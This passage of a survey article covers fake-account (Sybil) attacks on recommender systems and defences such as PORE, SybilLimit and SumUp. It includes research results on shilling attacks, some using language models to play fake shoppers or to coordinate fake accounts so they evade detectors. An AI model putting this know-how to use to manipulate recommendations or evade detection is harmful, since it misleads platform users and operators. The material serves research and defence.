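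Christiano concludes that the limits on the damage from each dishonest account aren't tight enough to discourage someone from opening many. An attacker can also worsen the bound by having fake accounts interact with one another, because T counts all rounds, not just those that involve an honest user.

One possible remedy is to require newcomers to put down a deposit large enough to cover the harm they could do in their next interaction, and to return it if the interaction goes well. Christiano leaves this as an open problem.

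The protocol is also far from practical. It handles one interaction at a time and needs a heavy central calculation. It decides whether to accept a proposed film but doesn't find the best one. In a related application, where users do one another favours, Christiano estimates that the current bounds require tens of thousands of interactions per user and that better bounds might reduce that to hundreds.

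### A logarithmic cost for pooling advice

A later paper, *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016), achieves a much smaller loss in a different setting. Users repeatedly choose among M "experts", which can be any sources of advice, including simple rules. After each choice, the user learns how well every expert would have done and posts the results publicly. Fake users can post anything.

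The algorithm learns which users each expert should advise. If a fake account reports that a good expert did badly, the algorithm mostly stops using that expert for the fake account and continues using it for others. If fake accounts praise a bad expert, Alice may receive its advice for a while, but the algorithm soon stops offering it to her because of her own results.

For a user who learns alone, regret over k decisions grows as √(k ln M). For an honest group H that makes up a fraction α of all users, with α below one half, the regret per member is on the order of

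√(k × (ln M/|H| + ln(1/α))).

Suppose there are a million experts and a million accounts, of which 10,000 are honest. Then ln M is 13.8 and ln(1/α) is 4.6, and dividing ln M among the 10,000 honest users makes it negligible. Ignoring constants, pooling reduces each honest user's regret by about 42%, even though 99% of the accounts are fake. The benefit shrinks slowly as the attacker adds accounts.

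The term ln(1/α) equals Yan and Van Roy's ln(1/(1 − r)), because α and 1 − r both denote the honest share. An attacker with enough accounts can imitate up to about 1/α groups, each as large as the honest one and with its own tastes. Alice then has to learn from her own experience which group she belongs to. Christiano shows that she would have to do this even if she already knew which accounts belonged to which group.

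This result is hard to use in a recommender, mainly because users must learn how well every expert's advice would have turned out. If two experts recommend different films, a user would have to watch both. Yu and colleagues rejected this assumption for DSybil because testing every item defeats the purpose of a recommendation.

### A manager who checks a few items

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) relies on a source of trust outside the user population. A manager wants to select the best items from a large collection, such as the top 10% of the essays in an online course, and asks many people to rate them. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, and the rest may collude, knowing exactly how the reliable raters behave. The manager also rates a small random sample of items.

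Without the manager's ratings, the task would be impossible when α is below one half. The attacker could create a group of fakes that copy the reliable raters' behavior but with the items shuffled, so that they praise a different set of essays just as consistently. The two groups would differ only in which essays they prefer. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's proof uses the same kind of symmetry, which the manager's ratings break here.

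The method has two steps:

1. An algorithm estimates each rater's list of top items. Two raters usually have no items in common, so it can't compare them directly. It looks for a set of lists that fits the ratings while following a small number of overall patterns. Reliable raters roughly agree, so their lists should form one large cluster, and there is room for at most 1/α separate clusters of that size.
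2. The manager rates some random items after everyone else has finished. The algorithm scores each rater's list against these ratings, averages the best-scoring fraction α of the lists, and turns the average into a final selection.

All the lists must be the same length. Without this rule, a spammer could give top ratings to half the essays and gain more influence than an honest rater who praised only the best 10%.

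β is the fraction of items to select, and ε is the acceptable shortfall in average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. If there are as many items as raters, each rater has to rate on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) items. The manager has to rate on the order of ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²). Neither number depends on the size of the collection. The table gives both for β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, without the unknown constant factors. The last column shows the number of ratings per rater that Steinhardt and colleagues hope a better analysis could achieve.

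| Reliable share α | Ratings per rater | Ratings by the manager | Hoped-for ratings per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800,000 | 5,300 | 690 |
| 10% | 100 million | 6,900 | 2,300 |
| 1% | 100 billion | 9,200 | 46,000 |

The manager's workload is close to the smallest possible and hardly changes as fake accounts increase. The raters' workload grows with the cube of 1/α, where α is the fraction of raters who are reliable, and is unrealistic even when half of them are. The theorem therefore shows that a manager can find good items when most ratings are malicious, but it doesn't provide a practical way to do so.

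Two assumptions limit its use in recommenders. The first is that the manager assigns items to raters at random. This is possible in a course or a paid project, but on an open platform people choose what to rate, and an attacker's accounts would all choose the attacker's product. The second is that reliable raters roughly share the manager's ranking, so the result is one list for everybody. Alice could get her own list by acting as the manager, but she would have to rate thousands of random items. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average quality of the selection, so some items in it may still be bad.

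### Using trusted data to choose from a short list

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant developed a more general version of this idea in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). Suppose 20% of a product's ratings are real, with an average of 4, and an attacker supplies four other groups of the same size, with averages of 1, 2, 3 and 5. Nobody can tell from these data which average is right, but an algorithm can list all five. This is called list-decodable learning, in which an algorithm may return several answers as long as one is close to the truth. In the related semi-verified model, the algorithm also has a few data points known to be genuine and can use them to choose from the list.

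Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, applied the semi-verified model to paid workers who label data. Their algorithm can succeed even if 80% of workers are malicious, and the number of trusted checks it needs doesn't grow with the amount of data.

A simplified case with 20 perfectly accurate workers and 80 fakes shows how this is possible. If more than 80 workers give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is honest, so the answer is right. Otherwise, at least 20 workers gave each answer. A trusted expert then checks the question, and the algorithm removes everyone who got it wrong, including at least 20 fakes and no honest workers. After four such checks, no fakes remain. The fakes can delay their removal only by giving correct answers. Zeng and Shen's full algorithm also allows honest workers to make occasional mistakes.

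This depends on asking many workers the same questions, and on those questions having correct answers. In a recommender, most honest users haven't rated a given film, and those who have may reasonably disagree. New fake accounts could also replace the ones the algorithm removes.

*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) notes that almost all statistical tasks become impossible when an attacker controls a large fraction of the data, so researchers settle for a list of possible answers. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) points out that the error in semi-verified learning typically depends on the honest share of the data and doesn't shrink as the number of clean samples grows. By contrast, the average distortion in Yan and Van Roy's result approaches zero as Alice rates more films.

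*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the lists that earlier algorithms produced. Even the best answer on those lists was only roughly right, and a few trusted data points can identify that answer but can't make it much more precise. The paper studies how accurate such lists can be. A short, accurate list would give much better results from the same trusted data, but the best way to combine trusted and untrusted data remains an open question.

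### The guarantees compared

The table leaves out certified training, a defense suited to attacks with few fake users. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies it to recommenders. "Logarithmic", "polynomial" and "linear" describe how the harm, or the work needed to prevent it, grows as the attacker adds accounts.

| Guarantee | Trusted input | Growth with the number of fakes | Who bears the cost | Not protected |
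|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resnick and Sami's influence limiter | The target user's ratings | Logarithmic, in the information lost from each honest rater | Target users, who get less accurate predictions while honest raters build up credit | Later predictions that fake ratings distort indirectly; attacks with more fakes than the operator planned for |
| Yu and colleagues' DSybil | The target user's feedback | Logarithmic, in the number of bad items consumed | Each target user separately | People with no active guides; fine distinctions of quality |
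| Yan and Van Roy's linear filtering | The target user's ratings | Logarithmic, in total distortion and in the ratings needed | Each target user, who must rate more items | Any single targeted item |
| *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* | Honest users' reports of their payoffs | Linear, if fakes are as active as other participants | Honest users as a group | Communities with many fakes per honest user; choosing the best of several items |
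| Christiano's pooling of expert advice | Each honest user's own results | Less than logarithmic: regret grows with the square root of ln(1/α) | Each honest user | Users who learn only about the option they chose |
| Steinhardt and colleagues' curation method | The manager's ratings of random items | Polynomial (cubic in 1/α) for raters; logarithmic for the manager | Mostly the honest raters | Platforms where people choose what to rate; personal tastes; any single item |
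| Zeng and Shen's crowd labelling | An expert's answers to a few questions | Linear in the number of checks, in the simplified case | The employer, who pays for the checks and labels | Matters of taste; sparse ratings; fakes that join later |

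## Experiments that inject fake users into rating data

Ordinary recommenders have no such guarantees, so researchers test how vulnerable they are by attacking copies. They add fake users to a public dataset, retrain the recommender and measure how its recommendations change.

### The standard design

The experimenter picks a target item and adds fake users, usually 0.5% to 5% as many as there are real users. Each fake user gives the target the highest rating and rates some other items to resemble a real person. The usual measure is the hit ratio, the share of real users who get the target in their top recommendations (normally the top ten). Yan and Van Roy ran a similar Netflix test but measured changes in predicted ratings.

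Lam and Riedl described two simple attacks in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), and researchers still use them for comparison. In both, the fake users rate randomly chosen items. The "random attack" draws their ratings from the distribution of all ratings, while the "average attack" uses the distribution for each item. In 2018, Fang and colleagues tested both attacks against a recommender based on random walks, along with their own attack, which calculates which items the fake users should rate. They used ratings from 943 MovieLens users and 5,073 customers of Amazon's video service. The table shows the hit ratio, averaged over ten randomly chosen target items.

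| Dataset | Fake users | No attack | Average attack | Fang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 9 (1%) | 0.22% | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| MovieLens | 47 (5%) | 0.22% | 0.49% | 1.68% |
| Amazon video | 51 (1%) | 0.19% | 3.97% | 6.25% |
| Amazon video | 254 (5%) | 0.19% | 27.75% | 29.66% |

With 1% fake users, the newer attack raised the target's audience from about two people to six or seven on MovieLens, and from about ten to 317 on Amazon. The study's most quoted result is that 1% fakes can multiply an unpopular item's audience by 580. That happened on the Amazon data, where the hit ratio rose from 0.01% to 5.76%, and the multiple is so large because almost nobody saw the item before the attack.

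The two datasets differ mainly in how many honest ratings each item has. The average item has about 59 ratings in the MovieLens data and fewer than five in the Amazon data, so 51 fake users outnumber the honest raters of an average Amazon item by more than ten to one. Fang and colleagues also suspect that sparse data make it easier for a fake user to resemble many real ones.

The choice of dataset mattered even more when the same fake users were added to a different kind of recommender, one that approximates the table of ratings with a few hidden factors. On Amazon, adding 1% fake users put the target on 41.6% of lists, and the average attack put it on 41.5%. On MovieLens, neither attack raised the hit ratio by more than about a fifth.

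Huang, Mu and colleagues attacked recommenders that use neural networks in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021). They trained a model to imitate the recommender under attack and used it to design the fake profiles. With 5% fake users, an unpopular target item reached about 53 times more users on data from the music site Last.fm. On a larger MovieLens dataset with 6,040 users, some 300 fake accounts got a random target item to 0.99% of users, or about 60 people, compared with about 50 for the best older attack.

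An attacker doesn't need full information about the recommender system. When Huang and colleagues let the attacker see 30% of the ratings, the hit ratio fell only from 0.99% to 0.92%. Their attack also worked on neural networks whose structure the attacker didn't know.

### Fake users played by language models

Older attacks fill in fake profiles by formula. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, used a language model instead. The model generated fictional shoppers who might like the target product, then rated and reviewed other products as those shoppers might. The attack needed no access to the site's internal data.

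The researchers added 5% fake users to three small sets of Amazon ratings. The table shows the hit ratio for a recommender based on hidden factors, with the best of six older attacks for comparison.

| Products | Best older attack | Language-model attack |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Car products | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| Pet supplies | 11.6% | 9.3% |

So the language model didn't reliably reach more people than the formulas. It had a clearer advantage against recommenders that also learn from the text of reviews. On one of these, the target book appeared in 1.1% of lists, compared with 0.7% for the best older attack with machine-written reviews. Without its own reviews, the language-model attack also fell to 0.7%. The fifth of users with the fewest ratings were more likely than others to be recommended the target, probably because the recommender had so little data on them.

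In the attack by Gu and colleagues, each fake user acts alone. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model that coordinates the whole group. The model monitors the recommendations that the fake accounts receive, and changes what the accounts do or makes them inactive when the campaign stalls or seems likely to attract attention. Most of the accounts' activity is ordinary rating.

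Nguyen and colleagues tested a new fake-user attack on six datasets and eleven recommenders, comparing it with earlier attacks that used the same number of fake users. On the small MovieLens dataset, the new attack got an unpopular target to 4.0% of users of one recommender, compared with 0.18% without an attack and about 1.4% with the best earlier attack. Recommendations for real users otherwise stayed nearly as accurate as before. A campaign took about 24 minutes of computing.

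The size of the improvement is uncertain. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues ran their coordinated attack and two earlier attacks with the same language models. With Claude Opus 4.5, the coordinated attack reached 4.2% of users and the earlier ones reached 3.4% and 3.5%. It therefore reached about a fifth more users than the earlier attacks, rather than nearly three times as many. The choice of language model made more difference than the choice of attack. With Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, the coordinated attack reached only 2.2% of users.

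Its hit ratios are also far below the 42% that the crude average attack achieved on sparse Amazon data in 2018. Coordination seems to help mainly by making the fakes harder to detect.

### Detecting fakes by their ratings

A detector looks for accounts whose ratings differ statistically from those of real users. Fang and colleagues trained one on 150 real users and 150 fakes made with the same attack it was later tested against, which gave it a considerable advantage. Its features included how far an account's ratings were from each item's average.

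On the Amazon data with 1% fakes, the detector caught 78% of the fakes but also flagged 7% of the real users. Since there were 100 times as many real users, it flagged about 40 fakes and 370 real people, so the operator would have to delete about nine real accounts for every fake. After Fang and colleagues removed all flagged accounts, the target still appeared in 2.0% of lists, down from about 6%. With 5% fakes, it appeared in 17.9%, down from about 29%.

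Huang and colleagues used a different detector, which worked well against older attacks but classified about 30% of their own fake users as real. Gu and colleagues tried two detectors, and both did worst against the accounts run by a language model.

Nguyen and colleagues report the sharpest drop. They tested five detectors, two of which look for groups of accounts that behave alike. They scored each with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged accounts that are fake. On the small MovieLens dataset, the detectors scored between 0.80 and 0.93 against two earlier language-model attacks but only 0.33 to 0.35 against the coordinated attack, where they caught about a third of the fakes.

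These scores probably don't carry over to a real service. The published figures together imply that roughly a third to a half of the accounts in the detection tests were fake. If only 1% were fake, a much larger share of the flagged accounts would be real people, even for the detectors that scored 0.9. Against the coordinated attack, the detectors classified only 36% to 40% of accounts correctly, which is worse than random guessing, so an operator facing this attack should have ignored them.

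Such detectors come with no guarantee because their accuracy is limited by how much fakes differ from real users. Let d be the largest difference, across all kinds of profile, between how likely a fake and a real user are to have that kind. If a detector judges accounts one at a time, the share of fakes it catches can exceed the share of real users it flags by at most d. In Fang and colleagues' Amazon test, the detector caught 78% of fakes and flagged 7% of real users, a gap of 71 percentage points, so those fakes were still easy to distinguish. If an attacker reduced d to 10 points, a detector that flagged 5% of real users could catch at most 15% of the fakes. If the fakes were perfect imitations, it would catch 5% of them, the same share as if it flagged 5% of all accounts at random.

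A fake profile can't imitate a random user perfectly, because it has to rate the target item. But a copy of a real profile with one added rating looks just like a real person who enjoyed that item. A sudden rush of such profiles may be suspicious, and detectors that look at groups can pick it up, but the same rush happens when an item becomes popular.

### PORE: voting among random samples

Jia and colleagues call the contest between attacks and detectors a cat-and-mouse game, and designed PORE to avoid it. PORE doesn't look for fakes. It trains many recommenders on small random samples of users, most of which should contain no fakes if there are few of them. On the small MovieLens dataset, it works like this:

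1. Choose 200 of the 943 users at random and train an ordinary recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Have that recommender suggest one film to each of the 200.
3. Repeat this for 100,000 random samples. Alice will be in about 21% of them.
4. Recommend to Alice the ten films that these recommenders suggested to her most often.

PORE can use any recommendation algorithm in the first step. A system is (e, r)-robust for Alice if at least r of her ten films would stay on her list whatever ratings e fake users submitted. This must hold even if the attacker knows the algorithm and everyone's ratings, and each fake user rates every film.

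The guarantee comes from counting votes. Let q be the share of the samples containing Alice that have no fakes in them. At worst, the attacker controls every vote from the other samples. To leave fewer than r of her original films on the list, the attacker has to lift 11 − r other films above the weakest of those r. The clean samples can give r films at most q/r of the votes each, while the attacker can give 11 − r films a share of (1 − q)/(11 − r) each. PORE can therefore guarantee r films only if

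q/r > (1 − q)/(11 − r), which simplifies to r < 11q.

Each additional fake removes about a fifth of the remaining clean samples, so q falls quickly.

| Fake users | Samples with no fakes | Most films PORE can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 8 |
| 3 | 49% | 5 |
| 5 | 31% | 3 |
| 10 | 9% | 1 |
| 11 | 7% | 0 |
| 100 | almost none | 0 |

The last column assumes that the clean samples divide their votes evenly among exactly the right films. Real votes are more scattered, so the guarantee is usually weaker. Even in the best case, it disappears at 11 fakes, or 1.2% of the number of real users. On the MovieLens data with 6,040 users, where Jia and colleagues normally used samples of 500, the best-case guarantee disappears at 28 fakes, or less than 0.5% of the number of real users.

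Smaller samples would help, because fewer of them would contain fakes. With 20 users per sample and 100 fakes, about 14% of Alice's samples would still be clean, enough to guarantee one film at best. But a recommender trained on 20 people's ratings has little data about films, and its suggestions would vary so much that the votes would probably be too scattered to guarantee anything. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and describe protection against a large share of fakes as an open problem.

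When there is no attack, PORE reduces accuracy only slightly. Jia and colleagues measured accuracy by hiding a quarter of each user's ratings and counting how many of the ten recommended films were ones whose ratings had been hidden.

| Users | Algorithm | Ordinary recommender | With PORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 943 | Item similarity | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| 943 | Personalised ranking | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| 6,040 | Item similarity | 27.0% | 26.3% |
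| 6,040 | Personalised ranking | 32.4% | 36.3% |

This comparison used larger samples, with 300 users on the smaller dataset and 1,000 on the larger. With samples of 300, the guarantee disappears at seven fake users. PORE cannot train on every possible sample, so it estimates the votes from the samples it draws. The resulting guarantees are correct for all users at once with 99.9% confidence.

PORE does improve on earlier methods. Jia and colleagues adapted an earlier voting method, designed for software that sorts inputs into categories, and found that a single fake reduced its guarantee to zero on a dataset of ten million ratings. They also suggest that limiting how many films each fake can rate would strengthen the guarantees. PORE currently allows one fake to rate all 1,682 films, which few real people would do.

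PORE's guarantee does not, however, stop a seller from promoting one product. It limits how many of Alice's ten films an attacker can remove, but the seller needs only one place on the list, and even a guarantee that nine films will stay would leave one free. Jia and colleagues leave open how to limit the number of people who receive a promoted item.

PORE treats all accounts alike and has to rely on most of its samples being clean, whereas DSybil and the influence limiter learn from Alice which accounts to trust.

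### Reporting videos to spoil everyone's recommendations

Some recent guarantees concern the content people see. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) introduced a recommender that is guaranteed to keep the average share of unwanted items below a chosen limit, using the "Not Interested" button found on many video sites. The system gives each video a risk score, which estimates how likely a user is to press the button, and hides videos that score above a threshold. It sets the threshold based on how often a group of past users pressed the button, and replaces hidden videos with ones the user has already watched without complaint.

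De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, asked what a small group could do by pressing the button strategically. Nothing they do breaks the promise. If K of the Q users who determine the threshold belong to the group, and they report a share a of what the system shows them, the average share of unwanted items that other people see is at most

α − aK/(Q + 1),

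or zero if this is negative, where α is the promised limit. The group makes the system stricter than it needs to be.

This can have a large effect because hardly anyone uses the report button. On Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, the average user reports about 0.002% of videos. If 1% of users each report 10% of what they see, they raise the average rate by 0.1 percentage points, which is 50 times the normal rate. To lower the average, the system has to hide a great many videos that nobody else minds.

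De Toni and colleagues tested coordinated reporting of videos on Kuaishou data, with about 40 coordinated users out of roughly 4,000. A standard measure of ranking quality fell by up to 20% for everyone else, and up to 80% of the videos recommended to them were ones they had already watched. To do that much damage, the group would have to know the platform's hidden risk scores, so that it could report the videos the system was least likely to hide. When about eight users reported 10% of their videos, ranking quality fell by 10% if they chose videos using the risk scores and by 2% if they used the number of likes instead.

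The group couldn't suppress a particular category of video. Reporting only videos with a certain tag reduced that tag's exposure no more than reporting the same number of videos at random, because the threshold depends on the number of reports, not on which videos are reported.

De Toni and colleagues suggest giving each user a personal threshold based only on that user's reports. In their tests, this removed most of the damage and cut the number of repeated videos by about 99%. DSybil protects Alice in much the same way and has a similar drawback. A person who has never pressed the button has no reports on which to base a personal threshold, so De Toni and colleagues propose starting new users with a standard one and adjusting it later.

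The attack doesn't require fake accounts, because 40 real people could do the same, so certification would not prevent it.

### From test data to a live service

Most of these experiments stop at 5% fake users, but a real attack could be larger. A botnet of 100,000 machines with one account each would add 10% to a service with a million honest users. A percentage tested on one service is also a poor guide to another, because the difference between the MovieLens and Amazon results suggests that an attack's effect depends on the number of fake users per honest rater of the target item.

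The data also differ from a modern platform's. The small MovieLens dataset dates from the 1990s, and its users rated 6.3% of the films on average, compared with 0.18% in the 2023 data. Gu and colleagues used more recent and sparser data but kept only users and products with at least five ratings, which excluded the new products that would be easiest to promote.

These experiments leave out the cost of fake accounts. Nguyen and colleagues report a time of 24 minutes, which covers the computing but not the work of opening and maintaining the accounts. Once that cost is included, an attack that reaches 2,000 people with 51 accounts may be very profitable, but one that needs 300 accounts to reach 60 people may not be worth the money.

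The experiments also don't include an operator who reacts to the attack. A real operator might delay new accounts' ratings, require proof of purchase or investigate an item that suddenly becomes popular. Nguyen and colleagues let their attack respond to signs of suppression, but no human staff were trying to stop it. *CoSimRec* (2026) simulates more of the process, with 200 artificial users who receive recommendations and respond to them over 30 rounds. It compares uncoordinated bots with coordinated accounts and tests defences such as lowering the rank of items whose support looks suspiciously synchronised. Because its users are simulated, it can't establish how real people would respond.

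A hit ratio measures how often an item appears on people's lists, not how often they choose it. Most people may ignore an item that appears on 42% of lists. Researchers can't tell from old ratings how many people would have followed the recommendation, so these experiments don't measure loss in Yu and colleagues' sense.

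## Accounts vouched for by other people

The fake users in these experiments consist only of ratings. On many platforms, users also have friends, and a real person's friendship is harder to get than an account. Researchers have tried to replace Douceur's trusted authority with friendships, so that people who know one another vouch for each other's accounts.

Suppose Mallory opens 10,000 accounts and links them all to one another. To connect them to the rest of the network, she has to persuade honest people to accept links from her fake accounts. These links are called attack edges, and their number depends on how many people she can fool, not on how many accounts she opens. If she fools 100 people once each, only 100 links join her 10,000 accounts to the rest of the network. A group of 10,000 real people would normally have far more links to outsiders, so software can look for groups that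 have unusually few.

Mallory can copy the whole network, so the bottleneck doesn't show which side is fake. As in Cheng and Friedman's asymmetric systems, the software has to start from an account assumed to be honest, such as the user's own.

### SybilLimit's random routes

Yu, Gibbons and colleagues (2008), in *SybilLimit*, turned this idea into a test that Alice's computer can run without seeing the whole network. It uses random walks, which repeatedly follow a random link from one account to the next. In a well-connected network, a short walk from an honest account can end up almost anywhere among the honest accounts but rarely crosses an attack edge. With a million honest users and 100 attack edges, a 15-step walk from a random honest account has at most a 0.15% chance of crossing one (100 × 15 / 1,000,000).

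The test works like this when Bob wants Alice to accept him:

1. Every account makes a fixed random table that pairs each incoming link with an outgoing one. A message from a given friend always goes on to the same next friend.
2. Bob sends his cryptographic key along a route of, say, 15 links. The account at the end stores the key under the last link the message crossed. Each link has room for one key in each direction.
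3. Everyone repeats this with thousands of independent tables, so Bob's key ends up in thousands of places. Alice collects a list of places in the same way.
4. Alice accepts Bob if his key is in one of the places on her list.

A million people with ten friends each have five million friendships, which gives ten million places for keys. If Alice and Bob each have about 5,500 places, they share three on average and have a 95% chance of sharing at least one.

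Because the tables are fixed, routes that cross the same link in the same direction merge. All the messages Mallory's fakes send through one attack edge therefore follow the same path and can differ only in how many steps they have left. This limits her to 15 places per attack edge in each repetition, as many as 15 honest accounts would fill. Her best strategy is to use each place for a different fake. Since 5,500 places produce three matches with Alice's list, that strategy gets about 45 fakes accepted per attack edge.

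A few of Alice's routes will enter the fake part of the network, where Mallory can create as many matches as she likes, so Alice also limits how many accounts she accepts through any one place on her list.

The number of accepted fakes grows with the length of the routes. If the network is "fast mixing", meaning that random walks quickly lose track of where they began, the required route length grows in proportion to log n, where n is the number of honest users. SybilLimit therefore accepts O(log n) fakes per attack edge. This bound holds for all honest users except a small fraction, most of whom are close to attack edges. In a simulation with a million honest users, SybilLimit accepted about 10 fakes per attack edge, compared with nearly 2,000 for an earlier version called SybilGuard. Mallory would need almost 100,000 attack edges for her fakes to outnumber the honest users.

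### Counting votes by maximum flow

A recommender can count votes without deciding which accounts are real. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a system designed for sites like Digg. SumUp treats each trust link as a pipe that can carry a limited number of votes, and looks for the largest number of votes that can flow to a trusted account, the collector. Cheng and Friedman's flow-based rules also use pipes, but they score each account separately, so many fakes can each have nearly as good a reputation as their owner. In SumUp, all the votes for an item share the pipes, so fakes behind the same attack edge compete for its capacity.

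SumUp gives links near the collector more capacity, because if every link carried only one vote, a collector with four friends could receive only four votes. Suppose the collector has 100 tickets and four friends. Each friend gets 25 tickets, keeps one and divides the other 24 among friends farther out, who do the same until the tickets run out. A link's capacity is the number of tickets that crossed it, plus one. An attack edge beyond the reach of the tickets can carry only one vote, however many fakes are behind it. SumUp starts with 100 tickets and doubles the number until it collects fewer than half as many votes as there are tickets.

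An attack edge close to the collector can carry many more votes. In one simulation, the attacker controlled one of the collector's four links and cast 800 votes against 400 honest ones. In SumUp, the collector reports bad votes, and the system then reduces the capacity of the links those votes crossed. Punishing the accounts wouldn't help, since the attacker could replace them. The first report cut the attacker's 800 votes to 97. After about 22 rounds, SumUp had removed every attack edge while still counting more than 80% of honest votes. It slowly restores removed links in case some were honest, so the attacker eventually gets some votes back.

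Tran and colleagues also tested SumUp on the friendship networks of YouTube and Flickr, with 100 simulated attack edges. It let through about one fake vote per attack edge on average and counted more than 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of users voted. On the YouTube network, SybilLimit let through about 30 fakes per attack edge.

### An item with 50 honest votes

Suppose an attacker has 100 attack edges and wants to outvote 50 honest people on one item. The table assumes that SybilLimit accepts 10 fakes per attack edge and 95% of honest users, and that SumUp accepts one fake per attack edge and counts 90% of honest votes. *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (Yu, 2011) reports the 95% figure.

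| Method | Honest votes counted | Fake votes counted | Attack edges needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50 | Unlimited | 0 |
| SybilLimit | about 48 | 1,000 | 5 |
| SumUp | 45 | 100 | 46 |

On an average MovieLens film, with 365 honest ratings, SumUp would count about 329 honest votes and 100 fake ones, but the 1,000 fakes that SybilLimit would accept would be a majority. On an average Amazon product, with 12 reviews, a dozen attack edges would defeat SumUp. The attacker can also use the same attack edges to vote on every other item, unless the collector reports the bad votes.

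No other test for bottlenecks could do much better. Yu and colleagues prove that any method relying only on how fast a network mixes must accept on the order of one fake per attack edge. In the proof, the attacker attaches a small group of fakes to each of some honest people by a single link. The enlarged network still mixes quickly, so it looks like a normal network with a few more people. For example, a single fake with one honest friend looks like a newcomer who knows only one person on the site.

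This limit matters more in a recommender, where few honest people rate each item, than in systems where they all take part. With a million honest members, an agreement protocol that tolerates one fake for every two honest participants could withstand 50,000 attack edges, even at 10 fakes per edge. SumUp's feedback can bring the number of fake votes below the limit because it uses the collector's opinion of the items as well as the network.

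### Suspicious stories on Digg

Tran and colleagues looked for real attacks by running SumUp on Digg's votes from December 2004 to September 2008. They used the account of Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, as the collector. SumUp counted a large share of the votes for most of the 137,480 stories that Digg had marked as popular, but it counted less than half of the votes for about 800 of them.

They inspected 30 of those 800 by hand. In ten, an unusually large share of the voters had registered on the day the story was submitted. Four had attracted very few votes, and one was an advertisement. The other 15 showed no obvious sign of an attack. Stories for which SumUp counted fewer votes also tended to get more "buries", Digg's negative votes, after reaching the front page.

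This is reasonable evidence that some of the stories benefited from fake votes, but nobody knew which accounts were fake. Most of the uncounted votes came from accounts with few or no links to the main network, and some of these accounts could have belonged to real newcomers. The attackers had little reason to make friends at the time, since they didn't know whether Digg's ranking took friendships into account. Links on Digg were also weak evidence of trust, because users created them just to follow someone's submissions. Five stories showed a more elaborate pattern, in which about 30 new accounts with similar names were all linked to one voter.

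### Do real networks mix quickly?

SybilLimit's guarantee assumes that honest people form one well-connected network. Yu and colleagues tested this on data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal and on a network of computer scientists who had written papers together. They found that random walks mixed well in 10 to 20 steps, but they had first removed people with fewer than five links. Other researchers kept those people and found much slower mixing.

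Yu, who led the work on both SybilLimit and DSybil, defends the removal by arguing that a service could require five links before it trusts an account, and that people with fewer could still benefit by adopting a trusted friend's judgements. But their votes would not count, which is a serious drawback for a recommender. In Tran and colleagues' data, the median user had two links on YouTube and one on Flickr, so the rule would exclude the votes of more than half the users of either site.

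Viswanath and colleagues (2010) compared several of these schemes with general algorithms for finding communities in a network. According to Yu, the community-finding algorithms made about as many mistakes as SybilLimit and a similar scheme, SybilInfer. This suggests that the schemes mostly detect which accounts belong to the same community as the starting account. If honest people form separate communities, perhaps because they speak different languages, a scheme that starts in one may reject accounts in the others as fake.

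Viswanath and colleagues also found that an attacker can cause many errors by placing attack edges close to a chosen honest user. Yu replies that an attacker with a fixed number of attack edges can't do this to everyone, so most users who judge accounts for themselves remain safe. He concedes that the attack would work if everyone relied on the judgements of a few trusted accounts. A site that produces one ranking for all its users has this weakness.

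### Fakes with real friends

The schemes also assume that attack edges are scarce, which is often untrue online. *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* (Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu, 2016) cites a study by Yang and colleagues of the Chinese social network Renren, where fake accounts had few links to one another and many to real users. If 1,000 fakes each had links to 20 real users, there would be 20,000 attack edges, and a limit of 10 fakes per edge would allow 200,000 fakes.

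Schoenebeck and colleagues call this a periphery attack, because the fakes resemble the many real people on the edges of a network who have few connections to its core. There is no bottleneck to find, and Schoenebeck's group cites simulations by Alvisi and colleagues in which existing methods did poorly against such attacks.

Their own method assumes that a random fraction of honest people will accept a link from anyone, while the rest always refuse fakes. It also relies on friends tending to be similar in things like location, education and politics, and therefore tending to have friends in common. A fake that befriends gullible people at random gets scattered friends who mostly don't know one another. The method approves only accounts with enough links within one neighbourhood of the network's well-connected core, and under its assumptions it provably approves no fakes.

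It also leaves out honest people on the periphery, because links alone can't distinguish them from fakes. Schoenebeck and colleagues argue that a large, representative list of approved accounts is enough for many recommenders. That may be true for popular items, but if a fifth of users were on the list, an item with 50 honest votes would keep only about 10. The guarantee could also fail if gullible people knew one another, since a fake could then befriend a whole group of them.

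Yu suggests using only friendships that show signs of real trust, such as video calls or regular private conversations. Written conversations are weaker evidence now that language models can easily produce them.

### Tournesol

Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos and say which one people should see more often. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, its founders, who include the scientist Lê Nguyên Hoang, set up a nonprofit association in April 2021 to run it. At first it relied on email addresses to keep out fake accounts, and *Tournesol* (2021) presents vouching as a future addition.

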